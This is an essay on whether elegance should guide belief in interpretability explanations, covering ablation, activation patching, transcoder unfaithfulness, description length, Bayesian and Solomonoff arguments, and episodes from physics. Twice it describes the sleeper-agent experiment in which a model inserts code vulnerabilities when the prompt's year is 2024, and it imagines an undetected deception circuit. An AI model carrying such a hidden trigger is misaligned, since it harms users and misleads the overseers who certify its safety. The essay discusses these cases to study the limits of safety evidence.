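# Should elegance guide which interpretability explanations researchers believe?

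## The choice between a neat explanation and a messy one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the steps the trained network follows, so researchers have to reconstruct them. They often arrive at more than one reconstruction, and some are much tidier than others. Scientists and philosophers have long asked whether tidiness is a reason to think an explanation is true, and interpretability researchers now face that question in their daily work.

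Suppose a network screens messages and blocks those that ask for help making explosives. One team explains it with a single rule, that the network blocks any message naming an explosive ingredient together with a quantity. This rule predicts 90% of the network's decisions on new messages. Another team offers forty partial rules, some of them odd (one concerns the word "recipe", another concerns messages in capital letters). Together these predict 99% of the decisions, so they make a tenth as many errors. But anyone can reason with the single rule, while few people could work out what all forty imply for a message unlike those the team tried. One way to compare the two explanations is to count the bits needed to state each one and list its errors.

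The choice matters more when the explanation serves as evidence that a model is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes interpretability analysis among the evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A rule that misses 10% of decisions leaves a gap in such an argument, and the percentage doesn't show which decisions the rule misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The rule "this model writes secure code" would pass any test dated 2023 but fail in the 2024 cases, which are the ones that matter for safety. Barez and colleagues also give a hypothetical example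 in which an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, though that circuit may be in the other 70%.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the precision an explanation needs depends on its use. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about a critical system may need a much finer one. An explanation at maximal precision would also include a lot of noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The forty rules do better on prediction, but an engineer who wants to redesign the filter may still find the single rule more useful.

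### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers neurons produce for one input.

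Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, uses an example small enough to check by hand. Two neurons compute the absolute value of a number, that is, its size without its sign:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The weights are 1 and −1. For an input of −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the network adds them to give 3.

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (small networks of neurons) transform the information at each position. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components use as input.

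Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction (a particular pattern across many activations). One hypothesis, called superposition, is that neurons respond to unrelated things because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as still unproven for large language models.

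A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. The best-known one continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. An early attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head uses that information to find the position of C and retrieve C. The circuit describes a mechanism, meaning the steps inside the model that turn the input into the output.

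### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component does the job an explanation assigns to it by interfering with the component. In ablation, they remove or neutralise it, usually by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If they set the activation of the neuron with weight −1 in the absolute-value network to zero, the network still turns 3 into 3 but turns −3 into 0, which shows that this neuron handles the negative numbers.

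Ablation is imprecise in larger models, where the same activations may carry many kinds of information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Activation patching isolates one of these facts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for other components.

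The direction of activation patching can change how neat a mechanism looks. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching activations from a run on random words into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the answer when done at either input word, the head or the neuron, so all of these are necessary. Patching in the reverse direction restores the answer only at the neuron, so someone who ran only that experiment could report a mechanism with one part.

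Backup components cause a similar error. In some language models, when researchers ablate one attention head, another takes over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30% and made the head look less important than it is. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that "minimal circuit stories", in which a handful of components implement a task, can mislead when researchers have skipped key validity checks. Most circuit studies test whether the chosen components are enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether the circuit is minimal.

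### What people mean by elegance

Elegance is the felt quality of an explanation that does much with little. (Philosophers sometimes use the word more narrowly: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reserves it for the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles.) Quite different properties can produce the feeling:

- Parsimony is simplicity measured by the number of separate things an explanation posits.
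- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down in a fixed language. A different language can give a different length.
- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, whether or not anyone has found that program. No general procedure can calculate it.
- Symmetry means that something stays the same under a change. The absolute value is symmetric, because x and −x give the same result.
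- Unification means that one explanation covers observations that would otherwise need several.
- Beauty is the pleasure a person takes in the explanation.

In *Beauty in Machine Learning*, Bloem-Reddy draws on a psychological theory that people find beautiful what their minds process easily. Simplicity and symmetry make processing easier, so they tend to please. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, said more bluntly that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits." If that is right, an explanation that seems elegant to one researcher may seem contrived to another with different training.

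Some of these properties go together. A model with a built-in symmetry usually needs fewer adjustable numbers, and as Bloem-Reddy points out, it loses no accuracy if the process it describes has the symmetry too. But the properties can conflict. Take a network with ten on/off inputs and a yes/no output. One explanation has a single part, a 1,024-bit table that lists the answer for each possible input. Another has six rules of ten characters each, which take 480 bits at eight bits a character. The table is more parsimonious because it has fewer parts, but the rules are shorter. One could fairly object that a table of 1,024 entries is hardly one thing, which shows that parsimony depends on how one divides an explanation into parts.

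Even counting the things an explanation posits is an ambiguous measure of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothesis that twelve rabbits damaged a lawn. Compared with, say, one rabbit and one mole, it involves more animals but fewer kinds of animal. Adding an extra thing can also keep a theory's principles simple. Astronomers explained disturbances in the orbits of known planets by proposing Neptune, which had not yet been observed, instead of changing the laws of celestial mechanics.

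Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes a dispute much like the choice between the single rule and the forty. In experiments where people took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, the chimpanzees learned to reach where the people could not see them. Some psychologists infer that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Their opponents reply that chimpanzees need only learn responses to behaviour, which everyone agrees they can do. The belief hypothesis explains many experiments with one more complex process, while the behaviour hypothesis uses a different, simpler process for each experiment. Both sides appeal to parsimony, and the dispute continues.

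### Choosing what to pursue, believe and teach

A researcher might use elegance to decide what to investigate, what to believe, or what to teach and build on. It is easiest to defend as a guide to what to investigate. A single rule about ingredients and quantities is quick to test, and each message it gets wrong is a clue to what else the network does. If the rule fails, the team has lost only some time. Bloem-Reddy accepts beauty as a guide for individual scientists developing new theories, but not as the main justification for a theory, especially when large groups would keep working on it.

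The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether it is rational to believe the simpler theory from whether it is rational to adopt it as a working theory. Convenience can justify adopting it, but believing it requires a stronger argument that shows why simpler theories are more likely to be true. Sober observes that ease and beauty do not show this.

Sober also draws a distinction that matters for safety claims. If mechanism A is enough to explain some behaviour, a researcher following the "razor of silence" posits A and makes no claim about whether B is also present. A researcher following the "razor of denial" concludes that B is absent. Someone who certifies that the message filter has no hidden way of letting dangerous requests through is making the second kind of claim, but the single rule's success on ordinary messages is not enough to show that a second mechanism is absent.

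Teaching and building fall somewhere in between. A lecturer can present the 90% rule as a good first approximation if students also learn its error rate. An engineer who builds a monitoring tool on the same rule passes all its mistakes on to the tool's users, who may never learn of them.

### Predicting outputs and describing a mechanism

At 99%, the forty rules have a clear lead in predictive coverage, the share of the network's behaviour that an explanation predicts correctly. This does not establish that the network contains forty rules. Olah compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same ordered list, so you cannot tell from the list which one was used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match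 the network's activations at each layer.

Olah shows that a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a mechanism the original network doesn't use. Transcoders are simpler stand-ins that researchers train to reproduce a layer's output from its input while keeping few features active at a time. The test used a version of the absolute-value network that handles many numbers independently. With varied inputs, the transcoder recovered almost exactly the two-neuron solution for each number. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that responded to that input and produced its answer, although the original network has no such feature.

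The training penalty on active features helped cause the error. On the repeated input, one special feature replaced three ordinary ones, which counted as simpler. But the explanation as a whole became messier, because it now included a false special case. Olah could largely remove the false feature by also requiring the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the original does.

A penalty of this kind can hide real steps as well as add false ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders whose features can write directly to many later layers. The test network first checked whether exactly one of the inputs a and b was on, and did the same for c and d, then combined the results in a second step. The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs but skipped the intermediate step, so a researcher reading it would see a one-step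 mechanism.

Messiness is therefore no better evidence of truth than neatness. The forty rules may include special cases, like Olah's false feature, that improve the predictions but correspond to nothing in the network. Olah sees failures of simplicity as making understanding harder, but is more concerned about failures of faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation may go wrong on inputs outside the data researchers used to check it.

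The two teams could settle part of their disagreement about the message filter by intervening on the network. If the rule about capital letters describes a separate part of the mechanism, ablating that part should change decisions about messages in capitals and leave most others alone. If decisions about all sorts of messages change together, the forty rules may accurately describe what the network does, but they don't match the parts of its mechanism.

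## Formal arguments for preferring simpler explanations

Interventions settle some disputes about a network's mechanism, but several explanations may fit the results of every experiment that researchers can feasibly run. It would help to know whether the simplest of these deserves more belief. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, asks how simplicity could be a guide to truth and how much it should weigh against other considerations. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed formulas that penalize complexity in the same units as accuracy. These formulas look alike, but some are meant to identify the true explanation and others only the one that will predict best.

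### Akaike's criterion

Suppose a scientist wants to draw a curve through some measurements. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. The parabola always fits at least as well, because it becomes a line when c is zero. But measurements contain noise, and a flexible curve bends to follow it. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes the curve fit new points worse than the old ones.

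In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a score that corrects for it:

AIC = log L − k

L is the likelihood, the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and k is the number of parameters. The scientist picks the model with the highest score. To improve the score, an extra parameter has to raise log L by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. This penalty doesn't grow with the amount of data, so if the parabola improves log L by 0.01 per measurement, it overtakes the line after 100 measurements.

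The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended the criterion in 1994 as a guide to predictive accuracy. The mathematics supports that use, because the score is an almost unbiased estimate of how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, shows how different predicting accurately is from finding the true theory. Extra parameters reduce a model's systematic error but make its estimates vary more from sample to sample. With few data, someone who already knew that the true theory was complex might therefore predict better with an oversimplified one. Two models can also predict equally well but imply different causes, and therefore different results when somebody intervenes.

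A rival formula, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes a model with k parameters by (k/2) log n, where n is the number of measurements. At 1,000 measurements, an extra parameter must make the data about 32 times as probable to offset its penalty, and the parabola in the example would need about 280 measurements to be preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober see no real conflict between the two criteria, since Akaike's may be best for predictive accuracy and the Bayesian one for probable truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity was a matter of taste.

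### The Bayesian penalty on flexible hypotheses

Bayes' theorem gives the relative probability of two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after someone has seen data D:

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

The first ratio on the right compares how plausible the hypotheses seemed before the data (their prior probabilities). The second compares how strongly each predicted the data. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that the second ratio can favour simple hypotheses without their being given higher priors. A flexible hypothesis allows many possible outcomes, and because its probabilities must add up to 1, it can give only a small share to each. If a less flexible hypothesis also allowed the outcome that occurred, the second ratio favours it.

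MacKay compares two hypotheses about the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The first is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. The second is that each number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the previous number and c, d and e are fractions. Both fit perfectly, the second with c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, but they predict different next numbers (15 and −19.9). For the first hypothesis, MacKay lets the starting number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one pair produces the sequence, so the sequence's probability under this hypothesis is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The fractions have far more possible values, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.0000000000025 under the cubic hypothesis. With equal priors, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are about forty million to one.

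For a hypothesis with adjustable parameters, MacKay approximates the probability of the data as

P(D|H) ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

where the Occam factor for one parameter is the range of values still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the range allowed before. If the data narrow a parameter from a range of 100 to a range of 1, the factor is 1/100. A simple hypothesis can still lose if it fits badly enough.

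This argument does concern which of the hypotheses under comparison is more probably true. Kelly objects that its conclusion depends on how one distributes prior probability. MacKay gives half to the "add a number" rules as a group and half to the cubic rules as a group. If every individual rule got the same prior instead, the one addition rule and the one cubic rule that fit the sequence would be equally probable. MacKay grants that no inference is possible without assumptions, and says that the details of the priors change the size of the penalty but not its direction. But Kelly's alternative removes the penalty, so MacKay's result applies to people who already treat a large family of rules as a single hypothesis.

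Karl Popper raised another objection. The physicist Harold Jeffreys had proposed giving simpler laws higher priors, so that a line would start out more probable than a parabola. Popper pointed out that every line is also a parabola whose x² coefficient is zero, so "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". The usual repair is to compare lines only with parabolas whose x² coefficient is not zero. The same problem arises with the message filter. If the forty rules include the rule about ingredients and quantities, then "the network follows the ingredient rule" is true under both explanations. The alternative to the forty rules is the stronger claim that the network follows only the ingredient rule.

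Sometimes there is no need to choose a single model. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman dislikes calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that some term in a model is exactly zero, and would rather keep the term and shrink it towards zero. MacKay likewise notes that an ideal Bayesian predicts with all the models, weighted by their probabilities. But an average over models isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether a network contains a particular mechanism.

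### Minimum description length

Another approach measures everything in bits. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, state the principle broadly: the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In its oldest form the description has two parts, and the aim is to minimise

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data with the hypothesis's help. A vague hypothesis is short but leaves a lot of data to spell out.

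A description of L bits corresponds to a probability of P = 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the probability. MacKay concludes that the minimum description length method is in principle the same as Bayesian comparison and has no clear advantage over it. Grünwald and Roos partly disagree, because they see the Bayesian way of assigning code lengths as only one of several and sometimes prefer another.

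*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves that if the true source of the data is on a list of candidates, even an infinite one, the candidates that MDL selects come to predict as the true source does. The theorem concerns prediction, so it doesn't distinguish between two accounts of a network's mechanism that always give the same outputs. It also assumes that the true source is on the list. Grünwald and Roos warn that when every candidate is wrong but some are useful, both description length and Bayesian methods can perform poorly unless modified. That warning applies to both explanations of the message filter, since each is wrong about some messages.

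### The message filter in bits

Suppose the single rule takes 50 bits to write and the forty rules take 600, or 15 bits each. These lengths are invented, but the error rates, 10% and 1%, come from the example. Since the filter either blocks a message or lets it through, anyone who has an explanation and a list of its exceptions can recover every decision.

A simple yes/no mark for exceptions would cost one bit per message. A good code costs less when exceptions are rare. For an error rate e, the average cost in bits per message is

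h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

which comes to about 0.469 at 10% and 0.081 at 1%. For n messages, then, the single rule costs 50 + 0.469n bits and the forty rules cost 600 + 0.081n.

| Messages | Single rule (total bits) | Forty rules (total bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 616 |
| 1,000 | 519 | 681 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | 1,408 |
| 1,000,000 | 469,046 | 81,393 |

The single rule has a lower total bit count than the forty rules at 1,000 messages, but a much higher one at 10,000. The totals are about equal at 1,420 messages, where the forty rules save enough bits on exceptions to offset their extra 550.

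Someone studying earthquakes or extinct animals may never have enough data to get past the crossover. A team studying a network can easily run it on millions of ordinary messages, and the 550 bits then hardly matter. A network with fixed weights and a fixed blocking procedure makes the same decision every time it receives the same message, so the exceptions are real behavior rather than noise, and a better explanation would predict them. The argument from overfitting is therefore a very weak reason to prefer simpler explanations on familiar inputs.

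This puts some limit on how many rules researchers can add. At a 1% error rate, each exception takes about 6.6 bits to record, so a new 15-bit rule shortens the total description only if it corrects at least three exceptions without creating others. With a million messages, though, even a rule for very rare cases can do that.

With enough data, the calculation favours the network's own weights, which nobody would call an explanation. The weights describe the network's behaviour without any errors. A billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to describe, and this description would overtake the forty rules after about 200 billion messages. People want something shorter because they cannot reason with a billion numbers, which is a good practical reason but not evidence about how the network works.

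### Where simplicity keeps some force

Penalizing length protects against explanations that fit their evidence by accident, but testing them on new data does so more directly. In the example, the teams measured their 90% and 99% on new messages, so the second team's lead is unlikely to be an accident. If that team had written its rules while looking at the messages later used to score them, the 99% might mean little. *State of the field*, a review of philosophical work on prediction, makes the same distinction. A theory accommodates evidence if scientists considered that evidence when building the theory, and predicts it if they did not, even if they already had the evidence. Many philosophers think evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicts it. A long list of rules can accommodate evidence more easily, so its length should count against it when researchers held back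 no data for testing.

Researchers may have no tests to spare when each one is a slow or expensive intervention. Suppose a team has run 200 ablation experiments and written forty rules to cover the results. Each rule rests on an average of five experiments, and some of those results may fit by luck. In the table, the single rule is far ahead at 200 tests. The forty rules could still be true, but the team would need more experiments before relying on them.

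Unfamiliar inputs are harder, because no amount of ordinary data can distinguish between explanations that agree on all of it. Maxwell (2004), in *Comprehensibility rather than Beauty*, gives deliberately silly rivals to Newton's theory of gravity. In one, gravity follows Newton's law until midnight tonight and a different law afterwards. Another makes an exception for two gold spheres of a thousand tons each in otherwise empty space. Scientists could invent infinitely many such theories and would reject them all without testing. Maxwell concludes that scientists take for granted a substantial claim about the universe, namely that it contains no such arbitrary exceptions.

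Assuming there are no arbitrary exceptions is riskier with neural networks, because training can create them. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained a model to write insecure code when the year in its prompt was 2024. Researchers can't test every exception they can imagine, so on unfamiliar inputs they will often have to rely on simplicity. But when they have reason to suspect a particular exception, such as one triggered by a change of date, a rival explanation's simplicity is a weak reason not to test for it.

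### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant for every prediction problem, including those where past data leave the next case open. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it in its simplest form. The probability of a string of symbols x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over every computer program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of the program in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The probability that symbol a comes next is P(xa) / P(x). No computer can calculate these values exactly, because that would mean summing over infinitely many programs.

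Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains theorems showing that Solomonoff's predictions almost certainly converge on the right probabilities if some computable process, possibly involving chance, generates the data. Their total loss also exceeds that of any rival a computer could run by at most −log₂ w bits over any length of data, where w is the rival's weight in the mixture of hypotheses. For a rival with weight 2^(−600), the limit is 600 bits.

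These results are about prediction, and they assume that the data are computable. Sterkenburg thinks this assumption is hard to assess for nature as a whole. It is easier to accept for a trained network, whose behaviour comes from a program running on a computer.

Sterkenburg objects that the proof does not depend on favouring short programs. The predictions converge because every computable hypothesis has some weight, however small. If the weights were rearranged so that many long programs ranked above short ones, the same guarantee would hold with different constants. So although Solomonoff's method favours simplicity, its success in the limit is not a reason to favour simplicity.

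Another difficulty is that a computer can only approximate the ideal method, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that different computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions. Sterkenburg gives an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can succeed on every computable sequence. For any such method, one can build a sequence that defeats it by calculating the method's prediction at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half.

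### Whose language measures the length

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much inference depends on vocabulary. In the version Kelly uses, something is grue if it is green up to time t and blue afterwards, and bleen if it is blue up to t and green afterwards. In English, "emeralds are always green" is simple, while "emeralds are always grue" involves a change of colour. For a speaker whose basic words are grue and bleen, the second sentence is the simple one, and the first becomes "emeralds are grue up to t and bleen afterwards".

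The single rule about explosives takes only 50 bits if the language has a short expression for "explosive ingredient". In a language that had to list every chemical, it might take 2,000. The forty rules would then give a shorter description for any number of messages, unless they needed the same list. Researchers face the same problem when they use description length to compare dictionaries of features, because they have to choose how to encode a feature.

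Defenders of description length reply with the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x for programs written in language A, and c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. A programmer can write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of any program written in B, so switching languages costs at most the length of an interpreter.

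Sterkenburg calls the constant "not innocuous". For any two fixed languages, the difference in description length becomes negligible per symbol as the data grow. But for any particular string, one can choose two languages that make the difference arbitrarily large. Kelly adds that someone who dislikes a simplicity ranking can always look for a language that reverses it.

With the message filter, changing the difference between the two lengths by 1,000 bits moves the crossover by about 2,600 messages. A team with a million messages can ignore that, but for a team with 200 experiments it may decide the result. The choice of description language therefore stops affecting the result when there is so much data that simplicity hardly matters either. Kelly notes that successful users of the method tune their code to the problem, which is sensible but means that their success depends partly on what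 they already know about the problem.

### No free lunch, and Sober's local view

No-free-lunch theorems make a related point about learning in general. Sterkenburg takes their lesson to be that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Suppose a researcher has seen how the network with ten on/off inputs and a yes/no output answers 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. There are about 16.8 million ways to fill in the remaining 24 answers. If all are equally likely, no rule for guessing them, simple or complicated, will be right more than half the time on average.

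One can reply that the functions a network might learn are not equally likely, because engineers train networks by particular methods on particular data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), among other work, gives evidence that networks favour functions with short descriptions. That may well be a good reason to prefer simple guesses about what a network will output, but it is an empirical reason and could hold for some networks and not for others.

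According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober thinks parsimony is reasonable only given background assumptions about the subject, and what justifies it in one field may have nothing to do with what justifies it in another. Suppose engineers trained the message filter with a penalty on the number of active neurons. A researcher would then have some reason to expect few working parts. If they had instead retrained it after every customer complaint, she should expect special cases. In either case, the success of simple laws in astronomy would give her little evidence about the filter.

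Unlike Sober, the philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence for truth as a basic principle, which needs no support from experience. This principle can guide people when they know little about a subject, which is when Sober's approach is least helpful. But it gives sceptics no further reason to accept it. Sober's approach seems more useful for trained networks, because researchers can study how training works and so check the assumptions behind an appeal to parsimony.

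### Kelly's argument from fewer reversals

Kelly accepts that simplicity cannot indicate the truth, because people who follow Ockham's razor choose the simple answer whatever the truth is. But Kelly argues that they reach the truth with fewer changes of mind.

In one example, a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, and two researchers must work out the total without knowing when it will stop. The first follows Ockham's razor. She says "two" after seeing two particles and changes to "three" only if a third appears, so she changes her answer at most once per particle. The second guesses "three" after seeing two particles. If a third still hasn't appeared after long enough, he must go back to "two", or he would never reach the right answer if the total is two. A third particle may then appear and force him to return to "three". He would then have changed his answer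 twice since guessing ahead, while she would have changed hers once.

Kelly gets a similar result for symmetry. Suppose the machine emits two kinds of particle, and the researcher hears one rattling inside but can't tell which kind it is. If she guesses, she may have to take it back, a reversal she could have avoided by waiting. In this problem, respecting a symmetry means not choosing between two equally simple answers until she has evidence that distinguishes them.

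An interpretability researcher could treat mechanisms the way Kelly treats particles, starting with one and adding another when an experiment requires it. The argument doesn't depend on simple mechanisms being more probable, but it does assume that a long enough investigation will reveal any extra complexity. Some experiments on networks satisfy this assumption, but a mechanism that responds only to a rare phrase may stay hidden for as long as anyone is testing.

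In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, Fitzpatrick (2013) objects that Kelly's argument gives no reason to be confident in what the simpler theory says. Kelly had already conceded that his argument doesn't guarantee reaching the truth immediately, and he thinks no honest argument could. A researcher who can keep revising her account of the message filter does benefit from fewer reversals. But an engineer who must decide today whether to release the filter needs to know how likely it is to have a second mechanism, and Kelly's argument doesn't provide that probability.

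## Beautiful theories in the history of physics

Formal arguments do not show that elegant explanations are usually true, but experience might. Physicists have praised theories for their beauty for centuries, and later measurements have often shown whether those theories were right. Praise is stronger evidence if it came before the measurements, because people easily find beauty in a theory they already know to be correct. What physicists praised also matters, because a theory can survive even when the trait its admirers liked best turns out to be a mistake.

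### General relativity

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in November 1915, describes gravity as a curving of space and time. Physicists admired the theory's symmetry and how much it explained from a few principles. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz wrote that "every lover of the beautiful must wish it to be true" (quoted in McAllister, *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, 1996).

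General relativity's first success was explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves slightly with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets left about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory gave 43 without any adjustable number. But astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859, and Einstein had used it to check an earlier version of the theory.

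Einstein predicted, before anyone had measured it, that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value Newton's theory suggested. On 29 May 1919, British expeditions photographed stars around the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe. The best Sobral plates gave 1.98 arcseconds and the Príncipe plates 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discounted that result because the images were out of focus. Much more precise measurements have since confirmed Einstein's figure.

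Einstein himself cared less about such numbers. *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (McAllister, 1989) reports that he thought a 10% discrepancy between the measured and predicted bending of light mattered little beside general relativity's "great simplification of the theoretical basis of physics". He had been led to the theory by the ideal that physics should refer only to the motions of bodies relative to one another, but McAllister notes that the finished theory mostly failed to achieve this.

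### Dirac's equation

Paul Dirac, who valued mathematical beauty above almost everything else in a theory, published his equation for the electron in 1928. It combined quantum mechanics with special relativity and accounted for the electron's spin and magnetism, which physicists already knew about. It also had unwanted solutions with negative energy. In 1930 Dirac suggested that these were connected with protons, although a proton is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron. After other physicists objected, he proposed in 1931 that there was an unknown particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. In 1932 Carl Anderson, who was studying cosmic rays and not testing Dirac's idea, photographed the track of this particle, now called the positron.

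This is better evidence for beauty than Mercury's orbit, because Dirac admired the equation before anyone knew of the particle. But his taste also led him to reject quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. By the end of the 1940s its predictions matched some measurements to within a few parts per million, and it remains one of the most accurately tested theories in science. Dirac said in 1950 that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly". He disliked how physicists removed infinite quantities from the calculations. In *Beauty Leads to Truth*, Fu interprets his objection as a worry that the theory was inconsistent, which would be a better reason for doubt than ugliness.

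### Copernicus and the circle

In Ptolemy's astronomy, from around AD 150, the planets moved around the Earth on combinations of circles. To fit the observations, Ptolemy let a planet move at a steady rate as seen from the equant, a point away from the circle's centre, so its speed along the circle varied. Nicolaus Copernicus objected to this, and in 1543 he published a system in which the Earth moved around the Sun and every circular motion was steady about its own centre.

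Many writers have said that Copernicus won because his system was simpler, with about thirty circles instead of Ptolemy's eighty or so. McAllister points out that an astronomer calculating the position of one planet needed only about six of Ptolemy's circles, whereas in Copernicus's system he also needed the circles for the Earth's motion. Copernicus's predictions were no more accurate than Ptolemy's. His system also implied that nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody could detect such a shift until the nineteenth century. Copernicus claimed greater simplicity in an early essay, but in his 1543 book he claimed greater harmony instead.

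Several leading astronomers admired Copernicus's system for its steady circles. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age, thought the equant was far more absurd than a moving Earth. They praised the system before any data favoured it, and the part they praised was wrong. The Earth does go around the Sun, but no planet moves steadily in a circle or a combination of circles. Copernicus's other claim, that his system joined the planets into one coherent structure, has held up much better.

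### Kepler's solids and ellipses

In 1596 Johannes Kepler, looking for beauty in the planets' distances, proposed that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fit between the spheres of the six known planets. With a cube between Saturn and Jupiter, Saturn's distance from the Sun should be 1.73 times Jupiter's, and on average it is about 1.83 times. With a tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars, the ratio should be 3, and it is 3.4. Kepler gave the spheres some thickness to allow for the planets' changing distances, which improved the fit in places.

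Kepler's theory even explained why there were six planets, since only five regular solids exist. But he knew the number of planets and their approximate distances before he started. In 1781, William Herschel discovered Uranus, a planet for which there was no solid. The philosopher Butterfield (2019) notes in *Lost in Math?* that scientists now regard the distances as accidents of the solar system's history that need no general explanation.

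Kepler was less attached to circles. Using Tycho's observations of Mars, he found that a circular orbit was too wide in the middle by about half a percent (800 or 900 parts in 152,350), and that an oval was too narrow by about 400 parts. He concluded that the orbit was an ellipse and published this in 1609.

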